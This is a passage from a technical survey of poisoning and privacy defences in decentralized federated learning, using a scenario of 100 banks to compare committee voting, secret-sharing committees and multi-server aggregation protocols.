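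In the experiment, corrupted peers added random noise to their updates, and corrupted committee members gave those updates scores of 90% to 100%. BFLC withstood a much larger share of corrupted peers than a plain average or the coordinate-wise median did. However, random noise is easy to detect, and attackers who send it give up their best chance of being elected to the committee, so the experiment provides little evidence about attackers who behave well first.

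*A Decentralized Federated Learning Framework via Committee Mechanism with Convergence Guarantee* (Che, Li and colleagues, 2021) describes a system that elects peers with middling scores instead. Committee members score an update by how close it is to their own. If the top scorers took over, only similar peers could win seats, so the first committee's data would determine the direction of all later training. Electing from the middle reduces this problem but does not stop an attacker who sends typical updates, and a bank with unusual customers would still score badly. Che and colleagues find that accepting the least similar updates makes training faster when everyone is honest, but this rule would give priority to poisoned updates.

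### Biscotti

Shayan, Fung and colleagues (2018), in *Biscotti*, try to let a committee judge updates without seeing them exactly. Peers are more likely to be selected for a role if they have more stake, which they earn by contributing accepted updates and serving on committees. The system works in six steps:

1. Before training starts, every peer generates random noise for each round and publishes commitments to it.
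2. In each round, a client collects noise from a few randomly selected peers, called noisers, and adds it to its update.
3. The client sends the noisy update to a committee of verifiers, along with a commitment to the true update. The verifiers use the commitments to check that the two differ only by the agreed noise.
4. Each verifier runs Multi-Krum on the noisy updates and signs the commitments of those it accepts.
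5. A client with signatures from most of the verifiers splits its true update into secret shares and sends them to a separate committee of aggregators.
6. The aggregators add up the shares and publish the sum, the commitments and the signatures, so that anyone can check the result.

The noise hides the update from the verifiers but never enters the model, so it doesn't reduce the model's accuracy.

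Clients can't supply their own noise because they could use it to disguise a poisoned update. A client that wants to send −9 could add noise of 10, so that the verifiers see 1. Shayan and colleagues argue that committing to the noise in advance prevents this, because nobody knows yet what the updates will look like. This seems to leave a gap, since a client can fit its update to the noise it has received. If its noisers are all accomplices who committed to a total of 50, it can send −49, and the verifiers again see 1. With the default of two noisers and 30% of the stake corrupted, a client's noisers would both be corrupted about 9% of the time. Limiting the size of the noise would reduce the damage.

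Corrupted noisers can also commit to zero noise, which lets a corrupted verifier read the victim's true update. With five noisers per client, this would expose only about 0.24% of honest updates, but that is still about one update every four rounds in a system of 200 peers with about 100 honest clients per round.

Adding much more noise isn't an option because it would also hide poisoning. In the experiments, Multi-Krum worked well at a privacy parameter of ε = 2 but was ineffective at ε = 1 and below. The privacy guarantee also weakens with each noisy update a client sends based on the same data.

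#### Results and limits

Shayan and colleagues trained models to recognise handwritten digits and predict credit card defaults. In each case, 30% of the peers trained on mislabelled data, such as defaults marked as non-defaults. Ordinary federated learning had trouble converging, while Biscotti was about as accurate as federated learning without attackers.

With only three verifiers, Biscotti took longer to reach the same result because the attackers often had a majority. Attackers with 30% of the stake have a majority in about 22% of rounds. Their influence fell over time, as the honest peers' share of the stake rose from 70% to 87%. An attacker that behaved well at first would gain stake instead. Shayan and colleagues leave this problem to future work.

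With 26 verifiers, the attackers could not get their updates accepted, and training needed no more rounds than it did without an attack. Shayan and colleagues chose this number to keep the chance of a corrupted majority below 1% per round. Over the 100 rounds they ran, the chance of at least one corrupted majority is still about 61%. The risk to privacy is higher, because 13 of the 26 aggregators hold enough shares to read every update. Attackers would hold at least 13 aggregator seats in about 2.5% of rounds, and the chance of this happening at least once in 100 rounds is 92%. These figures use the binomial formula, which somewhat overstates the risk for 200 peers.

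The design assumes that honest peers hold more than 70% of the stake. It also excludes backdoors and adaptive poisoning, in which the attacker tailors updates to the defence. This omission is serious for the banks because a corrupted bank would know exactly how the verifiers judge its updates.

Biscotti is also slower than federated learning. With 200 peers, 100 rounds took 266.7 minutes instead of 20.8, about 13 times as long (Shayan and colleagues report 13.8). The digit model had only 7,850 parameters, and they warn that the system might not scale to models with millions.

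### Dishonest votes

A corrupted member can vote for an accomplice's poisoned update or against an honest rival's. Abed and colleagues call the second attack *bad-mouthing*. It can reduce the rival's influence on the model and damage its reputation, which makes the rival less likely to be chosen for important roles.

Taking the median of the members' scores doesn't fully prevent this. Suppose five honest members score an honest bank's update 60, 70, 80, 85 and 90, for a median of 80. If two corrupted members join them and score it 0, the median falls to 70. If the pass mark is 75, those two members out of seven have excluded the bank. The attack works best when honest members disagree, so banks with unusual customers are the easiest targets.

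#### Making dishonest votes expensive

In *Defending Against Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning with Blockchain* (Dong, Wang and colleagues, 2023), voters must put down a deposit. They judge only the combined model, not individual updates. Each voter tests the model on private data and accepts it unless its score has fallen by more than 5% since the previous round. Voters in the minority lose their deposits to those in the majority. If the majority rejects the model, everyone who contributed an update also loses a deposit, including honest contributors.

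Dong and colleagues argue that rational attackers will vote honestly because a dishonest vote loses about 31% of the deposit on average. In their proof, they calculate this average by treating every possible share of corrupted voters, from 0% to 100%, as equally likely. But the incentive reverses when attackers have a majority. If three of five voters are corrupted, they can outvote the two honest ones and each gain two thirds of a deposit. Even in the minority, an attacker might accept the loss if damaging a competitor's model is worth more.

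In simulations of loan default prediction with 40% of clients malicious, the system's accuracy was 0.955, compared with 0.709 without the defence and 0.975 without attackers. However, the attackers in this comparison sent poisoned updates but voted honestly, so it doesn't show what happens when they also vote dishonestly. The 5% tolerance is another weakness, because ten rounds that each reduced the score by 4% would all pass, although together they would reduce it by about a third.

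#### Votes that others can recompute

In *PoCQ*, Abed and colleagues make validators publish the evidence for their votes. Every participant first publishes a hash of its update and the length of the update in each layer of the model. It then sends the update to a small group of assigned validators, between four and six in the experiments. Each validator compares it with the median of the other updates it holds, using two tests:

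- The *magnitude test* rejects an update if its length is less than 0.1 times or more than 2.5 times the median in at least two of the model's four layers.
- The *direction test* rejects an update that points clearly away from the median direction (a cosine similarity below −0.1).

The layer lengths are public, so anyone can repeat the magnitude test and expose a validator that lied about the result. Repeating the direction test requires the updates themselves. A participant whose update is rejected can challenge the vote, and the validator must then disclose the updates it used. The network permanently removes a validator that refuses or whose published numbers were false.

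Abed and colleagues tested false accusations with 20 participants, of whom three, six and then nine voted against every update they judged. The system removed all of the false accusers and no honest participants, and accuracy stayed between 75.8% and 76.8%, compared with 77.6% without an attack. But these accusers were easy to catch because their votes contradicted their own published numbers. An accuser that also falsified the result of the direction test would remain until its victim challenged it.

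False approval is harder to stop than false rejection, because only a participant whose update was rejected may issue a challenge, and an attacker has no reason to object when an accomplice approves its poisoned update. For example, an update with every sign reversed has a normal length, so it passes the magnitude test. If most of its validators are accomplices, they can publish false direction scores without being challenged.

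Honest validators can also miss poisoned updates. When participants had different kinds of data, *PoCQ* wrongly rejected about 1% of honest updates, compared with 8% and 77% for two earlier systems. It caught more than 90% of updates with reversed signs or added noise, but none of those from the attack in *A Little Is Enough*. Those updates were closer to the median direction than honest ones were, with an average similarity of 0.69 compared with 0.23. In the hardest test, six false accusers joined four participants who used another subtle attack. *PoCQ* removed all six accusers but also suspended four honest participants. This left the four poisoners among ten active participants, and accuracy fell to 67.7%.

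The method fails when attackers control the median. Accuracy was still 77.6% when eight of the 20 participants reversed their updates, but with ten it fell to 13.2% and the validators rejected 96% of honest updates.

#### A committee of shard leaders

*Enhancing Split Learning with Sharded and Blockchain-Enabled SplitFed Approaches* (Sokhankhosh, Hassan and Rouhani, 2025) tests dishonest voting in a system that divides participants into groups called shards. In each shard, clients train the first layers of a model and a leader trains the rest. The leaders form a committee, test each other's models on their own data and average the models with the best median scores. As in BFLC, scores determine the next committee, and nobody serves twice in a row.

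In the larger experiment, 47% of the 36 participants were malicious. They trained on poisoned data and, when on the committee, voted for the worst models. The final model's test loss was 0.325, slightly lower than the 0.339 without an attack. In the same system without a committee, the attack raised the test loss from 0.296 to 1.010. In a smaller experiment, where 33% of the nine participants were malicious, the attack also did not harm the system with the committee.

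These results look too good to rely on. Sokhankhosh and colleagues state that the system needs an honest majority on the committee and should average fewer than half of the leaders' models. Their experiments break the second condition by averaging two models out of three and three out of six.

The first condition is also doubtful. If the first six leaders are drawn at random from 36 participants, 17 of them corrupted, attackers get a majority about 28% of the time. Three corrupted leaders may be enough, because a leader doesn't judge its own model. Each honest leader's model then has five judges, three of them corrupted, so the attackers control its median score. The chance of drawing at least three is about 61%. The system's success at 47% corruption therefore probably depended on a favourable first committee.

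### Copied updates and copied votes

A peer that can read other peers' updates can also submit them as its own, to get the shared model or a reward without training. Lidin and colleagues describe this problem in open networks, where a peer can download someone else's update and post it before the deadline. Their defence is to assign each peer its own training data and check that its update improves the model more on those data than on other data. The banks can't use this defence because their training data are private.

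In *PoCQ*, a copied update has the same hash as the original, so all participants can see the duplication. Changing the copy slightly gives it a different hash. When four participants did this, Abed and colleagues detected none of them. Accuracy hardly changed, because a near-copy of an honest update is also a reasonable update. The greater danger is that copying earns the copier a good reputation, which makes it more likely to lead a later round. However, the copier would need the original sender's help to copy an update from the current round, since participants commit to their updates before disclosing them.

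Members can also copy votes. *DICE* describes validators who repeat others' verdicts to earn rewards without checking anything. This undermines the vote, since ten copies of one careless verdict provide no more evidence than the original. To prevent copying, validators commit to their results before revealing them. Rules that punish the minority may still encourage lazy voting, because a validator can try to guess the majority verdict.

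### What members can learn from the updates they judge

A committee member that receives a readable update can try to reconstruct the client's training data from it, just as a server can. BFLC stores every accepted update on the blockchain with the sender's address, so all approved peers can read it, not only the committee.

*PoCQ* shows each update to fewer peers, but this only delays the leak. If each of the 100 banks had five randomly chosen validators in every round, there would be a more than 99% chance that a corrupted bank sees at least one of an honest bank's updates within ten rounds.

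The system for challenging votes could make the leak worse. A corrupted bank could send a reversed update, wait for honest validators to reject it and then challenge their votes. To defend themselves, the validators would have to disclose their own updates and those of the other banks they had judged. The attacker would lose some reputation but could gain readable updates from many competitors at once. Limiting the number of challenges would help, but would also make false accusations harder to expose.

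Committee size creates a similar conflict. A larger committee makes it harder for attackers to control a vote, which usually takes about half the seats, but easier for them to read the updates, which takes only one. The committee of 21 that protects the 100 banks against a corrupted majority would include at least one of the attacker's ten banks in about 92% of draws.

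## Committees that compute on updates they cannot read

Franzese and colleagues avoid the conflict over committee size by giving each member only a secret share of every update. A single corrupted member then learns nothing, and an attacker must control about half the committee to either read the updates or falsify the result.

### The protocol step by step

1. The peers draw a committee by lot. This keeps the server's powers out of any single party's hands, provided that the draw is fair and the committee is large enough for the corrupted fraction.
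2. Each client trains the model on its own data. Nobody can steal the records from a central store, because there isn't one.
3. Each client preprocesses its own update, for instance by clipping it. A trusted server would normally do this. Giving the job to clients blocks no attack and even creates a chance to cheat, but it spares the committee a slow calculation on secret shares.
4. Each client splits the preprocessed update into verifiable secret shares and sends one to each member. This blocks data reconstruction from single updates, as long as the corrupted members don't outnumber the sharing threshold and nobody can read the messages in transit.
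5. Each client proves to the committee that its shares contain a well-formed update. This catches clients that cheated in step 3. The members check the proof together, so most of them must be honest.
6. The members combine the updates by secure multi-party computation. A corrupted minority can't omit an update, invent one or change its weight.
7. Every member sends the result to every peer, and each peer accepts the version that most members sent. With an honest majority, this blocks false models and also the trick of sending different models to different clients.

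The security proof compares this protocol with an imaginary trusted party that collects the updates and returns only the result. Franzese and colleagues describe a program, called the simulator, that is given the result but not the honest updates. It can still produce messages that look just like the ones corrupted peers receive, because a minority's shares are only random numbers. The attacker therefore can't learn more from the real messages than from the result. The proof assumes a perfectly fair draw, which commit and reveal doesn't guarantee.

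### Poison is hidden too

In an earlier example, ten corrupted banks cancelled out 90 honest updates of 1 by each sending −9. A server that sees the −9 can clip it to −1, which leaves an average of (90 − 10)/100 = 0.8. A committee that holds only shares of each update can't see the −9, because the shares of −9 look as random as the shares of 1. If clients clip their own updates, a corrupted bank can skip the clipping.

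The committee could do the clipping on secret shares, or each client could prove that it ran the whole preprocessing calculation correctly, but both are resource-intensive. Franzese and colleagues found a less demanding test. Let F be the preprocessing function and V the set of permitted results. They call F *computationally surjective* if, for every v in V, a fast algorithm can find some update u with F(u) = v. Then the client only has to prove that its result belongs to V.

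Checking that each shared update is in V, the set of possible outputs of F, is enough because a robust rule already allows for attackers that choose any update they like. Suppose F clips values to between −1 and 1. A bank that shares −1 without clipping gains nothing, since it could have started from −9 and clipped honestly to get the same value. Sharing −9 would be cheating, but the check would reject it because −9 is not in V.

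The shortcut fails if V contains results that no update could produce. For example, if F returned a number and its square, no update could produce (3, 10), but a test that accepted any pair of numbers would let it through. The client would therefore have to prove the calculation itself. The algorithm must be fast because the simulator uses it to find an update that produces v. A corrupted client shares only v, but the simulator has to give the trusted party an update.

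### Checking a one-bit vote

The simplest of the three rules that Franzese and colleagues adapt is robust stochastic aggregation (RSA). Each bank keeps its own version of the model and, for every parameter of the shared model, votes +1 if the shared value is higher than its own and −1 if it is lower. The shared parameter then moves in the opposite direction to the sum of the votes. Any list of +1s and −1s could have come from some model, so the preprocessing is computationally surjective.

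Each bank shares a 1 for a vote of +1 and a 0 for a vote of −1. If 60 of 100 banks share a 1, the sum of the votes is 2 × 60 − 100 = 20. The committee needs to know only that each hidden x is 0 or 1, which it tests by checking that

x(1 − x) = 0

A product is zero modulo a prime number only if one of its factors is. If a bank tried to cast five votes by sharing 5, the product would be 5 × (−4) = −20, which is 81 modulo 101.

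Opening this product separately for 100,000 parameters would be slow, so the members open one random combination of them all. Without random weights, errors could cancel. If a bank shares 5 and 14, the products are 81 and 20, which add up to 101, or zero modulo 101. With random weights of 3 and 7, the total is 3 × 81 + 7 × 20 = 383, which is 80 modulo 101, so the check fails. A cheating client would still succeed about once in 101 attempts here, but real systems use very large primes, which make this far less likely. As in the earlier checks, the members must draw the weights only after the clients have sent their shares.

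#### Multiplying shares

Shares in Shamir's scheme are points on a random curve whose value at z = 0 is the secret. With three members and a threshold of one, the curve is a straight line. If we ignore the modulus, a bank that wants to share 5 might choose the line 5 + 4z and give the members its values at z = 1, 2 and 3, which are 9, 13 and 17. A single member's share is consistent with any secret, but any two members can combine their shares to find the line and recover the 5.

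To test x(1 − x), each member multiplies its share by one minus that share, which gives −72, −156 and −272. These values lie on a parabola that starts at −20, the correct product, but finding it takes all three values. A corrupted third member can report −252 instead of −272. The parabola then starts at 0, so the illegal value 5 passes the test.

Larger committees have the same problem. If a threshold of t protects the shares, the members need 2t + 1 correct points to open a product, but an honest majority guarantees only t + 1. The paper describes members constructing the products locally, which would not be safe with a bare honest majority. It cites a 2019 technique by Boneh and colleagues that avoids the problem. The client knows all its own bits, so it also shares a proof that reduces the members' computation on the shares to additions.

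This is why the limit on corrupted members is one third when the combining rule itself multiplies shares. In the committee of 121, a threshold of 40 leaves at least 81 honest members, enough to supply the 2 × 40 + 1 = 81 points they need.

### Clipping and trust scores

The second rule is centered clipping. Each client converts every clipped value to a 32-bit integer and shares each bit separately. Any 32 bits represent a number in the permitted range, so checking that each bit is 0 or 1 also enforces that range.

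Franzese and colleagues had to change the centered clipping rule, which originally limits the length of the whole update. Their version limits each parameter separately. If the limit is τ in both cases, an update with 100,000 parameters can be about 316 (√100,000) times as long under the new rule. The proven guarantee for centered clipping doesn't cover this version, so they rely on experiments that show similar accuracy.

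The adapted rule also reveals more than it needs to. The committee publishes the sum for each bit position and leaves the clients to calculate the total. Suppose two clients submit the three-bit numbers 5 (101) and 3 (011). The total is 8, which could also come from 7 + 1, 6 + 2 or 4 + 4. The position sums are 1, 1 and 2, which rule out 6 + 2 and 4 + 4. The formal guarantee still holds, because it protects only what the published result doesn't reveal. But the members could calculate the total from their shares and publish only that. This would take almost no extra work, since it requires only additions and multiplication by public numbers.

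FLTrust, the third rule, needs a small public dataset that everyone trusts. Each client computes a reference update from this dataset and scales its own update to length 1. The committee weights each update by how closely its direction matches the reference. To simplify the weighting, clients rotate their updates so that the reference points along the first axis and each update's first coordinate equals its weight. For example, an update of (0.6, 0.8) has weight 0.6 and contributes (0.36, 0.48). The committee checks each update's length and format, and the encoding cannot represent a negative first coordinate.

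An attacker has the most sideways influence when its update is at 45 degrees to the reference direction, where it contributes 0.5 along that direction and 0.5 across it. FLTrust therefore limits attackers' influence but does not eliminate it. The 100 banks would also have to find public payment records that represent all their customers, which seems unlikely.

### Speed and accuracy

With sign votes, 100,000 parameters and 1,000 peers, a committee member spends about 46 seconds of processor time per round on aggregation, excluding training and the exchange of messages. Sign votes were about 30 times as fast as centered clipping, which would take very roughly 23 minutes for the same round, and six times as fast as FLTrust, which would take very roughly five minutes. Time grows in proportion to the number of peers, so aggregation for 100 banks would take about a tenth as long.

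Traffic may be a bigger obstacle. If each share takes eight bytes, a client voting on 100,000 parameters sends 37 MB in total to a committee of 46. With centered clipping, the client shares each parameter's 32 bits separately, so the total rises to about 1.2 GB. Franzese and colleagues reduce the traffic by generating some of the random numbers from short seeds.

They measured accuracy with separate software that ran the combining rules without the cryptography. Ten of 50 peers were malicious. These are the highest accuracies that centered clipping reached:

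| Attack | Handwritten letters, similar data | Handwritten letters, different data | CIFAR-100 photographs, similar data |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.7% | 91.7% | 48.0% |
| Reversed signs | 91.1% | 91.1% | 33.8% |
| False labels | 90.8% | 90.9% | 44.9% |
| Inner-product manipulation | 91.2% | 91.2% | 45.6% |
| "A Little Is Enough" | 91.4% | 87.2% | 32.8% |

The results for letters are strong, but on the harder photographs two of the attacks lower the model's accuracy by about 15 percentage points, or almost a third. Franzese and colleagues write that the rule works as well as it does in ordinary federated learning, but these results include no ordinary federated run for comparison.

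At least some of the tests used a clipping radius of 1,000. If that limit applied to each parameter, one attacker among 50 clients could shift every parameter's average by up to 20, and clipping would rarely have affected the attacks tested. Much of the robustness may have come from momentum, which the clients also used.

Sign votes require little computation per round but need many more rounds. In the tests on letters, both other rules reached higher accuracy in less total processor time.

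In another experiment, ten of 20 peers were malicious. Franzese and colleagues note that their full protocol cannot tolerate this many, because a committee drawn from these peers could not be relied on to have an honest majority. They tested this level because research on robust rules often does. The experiment shows that centered clipping still works with less precise numbers, but it does not show that a committee could withstand so many attackers.

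### Other ways to validate hidden updates

Two earlier systems, EIFFeL and ACORN, check clients' updates, although Franzese and colleagues describe them as checking clients' data instead. The two systems are closer to Franzese and colleagues' own protocol than this description suggests, because with sign votes or clipping, that protocol's committee also limits each update separately and then adds them up.

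#### EIFFeL

In *EIFFeL* (Roy Chowdhury, Guo and colleagues, 2021), a single server coordinates the clients, who help it check each other's hidden updates. The server can choose any test that consists of additions and multiplications with public parameters, such as a limit on an update's length or a comparison with a public dataset.

A test may involve thousands of multiplications, so the client does them itself and proves that it did them correctly. It chooses two curves, f and g, that pass through the two inputs of every multiplication, and a third curve, h = f·g, that passes through the outputs. It then splits h into shares for the other clients. The server announces a random point r, and the other clients use their shares to compute pieces of the answer. The server combines these pieces to check that f(r)·g(r) = h(r). If the client lied about any multiplication, the two sides differ at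 almost every point. With 4,000 multiplications and the 56-bit numbers used in the experiments, a false proof would pass about once in nine trillion attempts.

Because every client is also a verifier, a corrupted client can falsely complain that an honest one sent it a bad share. The disputed share must then be published so that anyone can check it. If ten of the 100 banks are corrupted, they can expose at most ten of an honest bank's shares this way. The corrupted banks learn nothing new from this because they already know those ten shares, and they would need 11 to read the update.

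EIFFeL tolerates malicious clients if they make up less than about a third of all clients. The server may try to spy, but Roy Chowdhury and colleagues trust it to check updates honestly because it wants a good model. A corrupted bank acting as the server might want a bad model. EIFFeL removes invalid updates instead of stopping, so one bad client can't prevent training. Franzese and colleagues don't specify whether their committee removes invalid updates or stops. With 100 clients, 10% of them sending poisoned updates, EIFFeL took 2.4 seconds per round to train a digit recogniser, without losing accuracy.

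#### ACORN

*ACORN* (Bell, Gascón and colleagues, 2023) adds proofs to secure aggregation with cancelling masks. Each client proves that its masked message contains an update within an agreed size limit. In one version, ACORN-detect, the clients then jointly prove that their masks add up correctly. The threat model allows for a malicious server. If a client cheats, the round fails and the server learns only that some client cheated.

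ACORN-robust identifies cheating clients and removes their updates. Each pair of clients that shares a mask must commit to the same one, so a mismatch exposes a cheating client if at least one of the two is honest. Every client commits to shares of the randomness before learning who its partners are, to stop two corrupted clients from lying together. This version assumes a semi-honest server.

Bell and colleagues compare how much data each client transfers when 100 clients each send 10,000 numbers. An unprotected update takes 31 KB, ACORN-detect 47 KB, ACORN-robust 365 KB and EIFFeL 94 MB. By the eight-byte estimate above, sign votes to a committee of 46 would take 3.7 MB. Both versions of ACORN therefore transfer much less data than EIFFeL or the sign votes, but they check only the clients, so the server could still announce a false sum.

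Size limits also do not stop every attack. Bell and colleagues cite evidence that attackers can still plant backdoors for rare inputs if they keep attacking round after round. This is a serious weakness in fraud detection, where the important cases are rare.

#### SLVR

SLVR, a defence by Choi and colleagues, tests whether an update works, not just whether it has the right form. Clients secret-share some of their private data along with their updates. A group of computing nodes then measures each hidden model's accuracy on other clients' hidden data and uses the scores to weight the updates. The method needs no public dataset, and the test data can change as the clients' data do. Against attacks designed with knowledge of the defence, SLVR was up to 50% better than earlier methods on CIFAR-10.

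Corrupted clients can still supply misleading test data, much as corrupted voters give false scores. It is also hard to keep corrupted nodes below half of a small random committee, as the protocol requires. Choi and colleagues use a secret-sharing scheme by Araki and colleagues, designed for three parties. If the banks drew three nodes at random each round, the attacker would control at least two of them in 2.6% of rounds, and the chance of this happening at least once in 100 rounds would be 93%. The implementation therefore suits three fixed, trusted organisations better than a rotating committee. A larger committee could use a different scheme, but testing whole models on secret shares would be slow.

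#### Protocols from 2026

Touat and colleagues find the median with a series of yes-or-no questions. Suppose five banks have updates of 1, 3, 4, 6 and 8. The committee asks each bank whether its update is at most 0. None is, so the median is above 0. Three are at most 4, so the median is 4 or lower. Further questions narrow the range. Each bank shares a 1 for yes or a 0 for no. The committee checks that each answer x satisfies x(1 − x) = 0 and counts invalid answers as 0. Ten corrupted banks can therefore change each count by at most ten, even if their answers contradict each other.

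The tree of committees spreads the work, and the top committee adds noise for differential privacy before it reveals a count. Touat and colleagues require that fewer than a quarter of each committee's members be corrupted. This is stricter than the one-third limit, but it lets honest members correct false shares of a product directly.

They criticise Franzese and colleagues for putting the whole load on one committee, but their own method also requires very large data transfers. They estimate that finding the median of a single parameter with 10% corruption could require one peer to transfer 392 GB in a network of 1,000 peers, and 1.99 TB in a network of a million. In the larger network, each member of a single committee would have to transfer more than 100 times as much. The tree has little advantage with only 100 peers.

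Aggregation rules that are easy to compute on secret shares can be weaker against attacks. Touat and colleagues tested their median on handwritten digits with 100 peers, 25 of them attackers using the attack from *Fall of Empires*. When peers' data differed moderately, the median reached 93% accuracy, compared with 98% for a more complex rule. When about half the peers had mostly one digit, the median reached only 18%, compared with 97%. They consider that the more complex rule takes too much computation to run on secret shares.

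*Privacy-Preserving Federated Averaging with Byzantine Aggregators in Asynchronous Networks* (Del Pozzo, Desreumaux and colleagues, 2026) presents a protocol for settings where aggregators may halt or drop messages and the network may delay messages indefinitely. The protocol randomly reassigns clients to different aggregators each round so that a corrupted aggregator can't keep excluding the same clients. It assumes that clients are semi-honest, so it doesn't address poisoning.

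*TIERSECAGG* (Joo, Hong and Shin, 2026) organises sign votes in two levels. Each local aggregator learns only which side won in its group, not the exact count. It may then report a false winner to the central server. If the false report is consistent, the protocol can't detect it and only limits its effect.

| Protocol | Dishonest parties it allows | Check on each hidden update | If an update fails |
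|---|---|---|---|
| Franzese and colleagues | under half the committee, or under a third if the rule multiplies | belongs to the permitted set | not specified |
| EIFFeL | under about a third of clients, and a server that spies but checks honestly | any public arithmetic test | removes it |
| ACORN-detect | malicious clients and server | size limit | stops the round |
| ACORN-robust | malicious clients, semi-honest server | size limit | removes it |
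| SLVR | under half the nodes, and a small share of clients | accuracy on other clients' data | lowers its weight |
| Touat and colleagues | under a quarter of all peers | each answer is 0 or 1 | counts it as 0 |

### What an honest committee can't prevent

A well-formed update can still be harmful. Suppose 48 honest banks vote to lower a parameter and 42 vote to raise it. If the attacker's ten banks also vote to raise it, that side wins by 52 to 48. All 100 votes are valid, so proofs of form, which stop only malformed updates, cannot reveal the attack. Del Pozzo and colleagues call attackers who send malformed updates *integrity-Byzantine* and those who send well-formed updates that sabotage training *model-Byzantine*.

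The result also reveals information. The attacker can subtract its own ten votes from the total, and if the other 90 banks all voted the same way, it learns how each of them voted. Averages can leak much more. *SRATTA* (2023) describes an attack that uses only the combined models, so it works even with secure aggregation. If the model starts with a fully connected layer, as a fraud model may well do, the attack recovers training records and works out which ones came from the same client. Sign votes probably resist this kind of exact recovery better than clipped averages, because they discard the sizes that the calculation needs.

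A corrupted bank that is both a client and a committee member can't approve its own false update, because the honest members also check it, but having both roles helps it disrupt a round. As a client, it can send valid shares to some members and invalid ones to others. As a member, it can falsely accuse an honest client of doing the same. The committee therefore needs a dispute procedure like EIFFeL's and a rule for replacing members that stop responding.

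### One corrupted member too many

Secret sharing fails abruptly once an attacker holds more shares than the threshold. Suppose the banks use a committee of 21 with a threshold of ten. An attacker with ten seats learns nothing from its shares, because they are consistent with every possible value of every honest update. With an 11th share, it can read all the updates exactly.

The other guarantees fail at the same point. The attacker's 11 members can accept an accomplice's update of any size, ignore honest banks or make up the result, and all the peers will accept the result because most of the committee sent it. They can also stop the round by staying silent. In the committee of 121, confidentiality fails with the 41st corrupted member, which also leaves only 80 honest members, one short of the 81 they need to open a product.

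The threshold must also hold after the round ends. If an attacker keeps the shares of ten corrupted members and steals an honest member's old shares a year later, the attacker can read every update from that round. Honest members should therefore delete their shares as soon as the round ends. Shares from different rounds can't be combined, because clients choose new random curves each round.

Public commitments, like those described earlier for checking a single server, could still prevent a captured committee from falsifying a plain sum unnoticed. They would not keep the updates confidential, because the attacker's members would still have enough shares to read them.

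## Servers whose power is split with other servers or key-holding peers

Franzese and colleagues replace the server with a committee, but there are other arrangements between that and a single server with all the power. The banks could send shares of their updates to two or three outside organisations, or keep a single server and let a small group of banks hold the keys needed to read the summed updates.

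### Outside servers that must not collude

In Prio (2017), each client splits its data into secret shares, sends one to each server and proves that the data meet certain conditions. The servers add up their shares and learn only the total. ELSA (2023) uses two servers to combine model updates. According to *VeilFL* (Mishra, Abidin and Preneel, 2026), ELSA keeps individual updates private as long as one server is honest, and it also checks for malicious clients.

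One honest server is enough for privacy but not for a correct result. Suppose two banks split their updates, 42 and 25, between servers X and Y, counting modulo 101. X holds 17 and 60, which add up to 77, and Y holds 25 and 66, which add up to 91. The combined sum is 168, or 67 modulo 101, which is correct. If Y reports 81 instead of 91, the total falls to 57. Y doesn't need to know either update to do this, and secret sharing alone doesn't reveal the false report. Y can also misreport its half of a validity check so that an honest bank's update fails, or stop the round by refusing to answer.

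Servers can also leak updates through the messages they exchange. Herath, Rahulamathavan and colleagues (2025), in *DSFL*, found such a leak in an earlier system called LSFL. A client with update w picks random noise ε, then sends w + ε to server X and w − ε to server Y. The servers combine their totals to get the average update, w̄. To help X find outliers, Y sends it

d = (w − ε)/2 − w̄

for every client. If one corrupted client tells X its own second share, X can work out everyone else's. Suppose an honest bank has an update of 4 and noise of 20, so X holds 24 and Y holds −16. The corrupted bank's second share is 10. X receives −8 − w̄ for the honest bank and 5 − w̄ for the corrupted one. The difference is −13. Doubling it and adding 10 gives −16, the honest bank's hidden share, and the average of 24 and −16 is the update, 4.

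X may not need an accomplice. If it adds half of its own share to d, it gets 12 − 8 − w̄ = 4 − w̄, the difference between the bank's update and the average. The new global model should be close to that average, so X can estimate every update once it sees the model.

In DSFL, Y measures distances for overlapping groups of clients, most with three members, instead of for individuals. Herath and colleagues argue that this prevents either server from solving for a single client's update. However, X sends Y the sum of its shares for each group, and Y can add its own shares to get the group's exact total. If two of a group's three members are Y's accomplices, Y can subtract their updates to get the third member's. If two of ten clients were corrupted and each round used six random groups of three, this would happen in about a third of rounds.

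Herath and colleagues write in their abstract that DSFL no longer depends on servers that don't collude, but their security analysis assumes that its two servers don't collude. If they did, they could read any update by averaging its two shares. The analysis also assumes that both servers follow the protocol. A malicious server Y could publish any model, and a malicious server X could decide whose updates count. With ten clients, DSFL takes 56 milliseconds and 1.1 MB per round, compared with about a second and 13.2 MB for a system based on homomorphic encryption (calculation on encrypted data). The experiments tested poisoning by up to 30% of clients, but not dishonest servers.

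#### When is the assumption credible?

The assumption that servers don't collude is most credible when they have different owners, staff and hosting, and each owner would lose a lot if the public learned that it had cheated. Two machines in one company's datacentre fall short because a single administrator or break-in could reach both. Even with separate owners, collusion is hard to detect. One server can give the other a copy of its shares without changing anything the clients see, and could do so years later if both organisations kept their records.

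Suitable partners are also hard to find. *Willow* (Bell-Clark, Gascón and colleagues, 2024) points out that in systems like Prio, the second server has to receive and process about as much data as the first. Its operator therefore needs ample resources as well as independence. If the first organisation pays for the second server, that operator's independence is less convincing.

A regulator and a cloud company might be a reasonable pair of servers for the 100 banks. If two banks were chosen at random instead, both would be corrupted only 0.9% of the time, compared with 10% for a single server. But at least one would be corrupted 19% of the time, and one corrupted server is enough to falsify the result.

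### One server and a group of key-holders

Flamingo, a system by Ma, Woods and colleagues (2023), in *Flamingo*, keeps one untrusted server and uses masks that cancel in the sum. The difficulty is that some clients drop out, leaving masks that no longer cancel. Suppose three banks send these messages:

| Bank | Update | Shared masks | Individual mask | Message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | +30 (with B), +8 (with C) | +12 | 55 |
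| B | 2 | −30 (with A), +15 (with C) | +7 | −6 |
| C | 4 | −8 (with A), −15 (with B) | +20 | 1 |

If C's message doesn't arrive in time, the server has 55 − 6 = 49. To get the sum of A's and B's updates, it must remove the masks they shared with C (8 and 15) and their individual masks (12 and 7), which leaves 7. If C's message arrives later, only C's individual mask hides its update, because the server now knows C's shared masks. The server must therefore never get both kinds of mask for the same bank.

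In the earlier protocol that Ma and colleagues improve on, called BBGLR, clients hold pieces of each other's masks and have to stay online to return them. Flamingo gives this job to a small group of clients called *decryptors*:

1. A trusted source, such as a public randomness beacon, gives everyone the same seed. Anyone can use it to calculate which clients are the decryptors.
2. The decryptors jointly create a public key. They hold the matching secret key only as shares, so none of them knows it. Clients accept the public key only if more than two thirds of the decryptors have signed it.
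3. In each round, the seed determines which clients take part and which of them share masks. Each client sends one message containing its masked update and encrypted codes from which the masks can be regenerated. It can then go offline.
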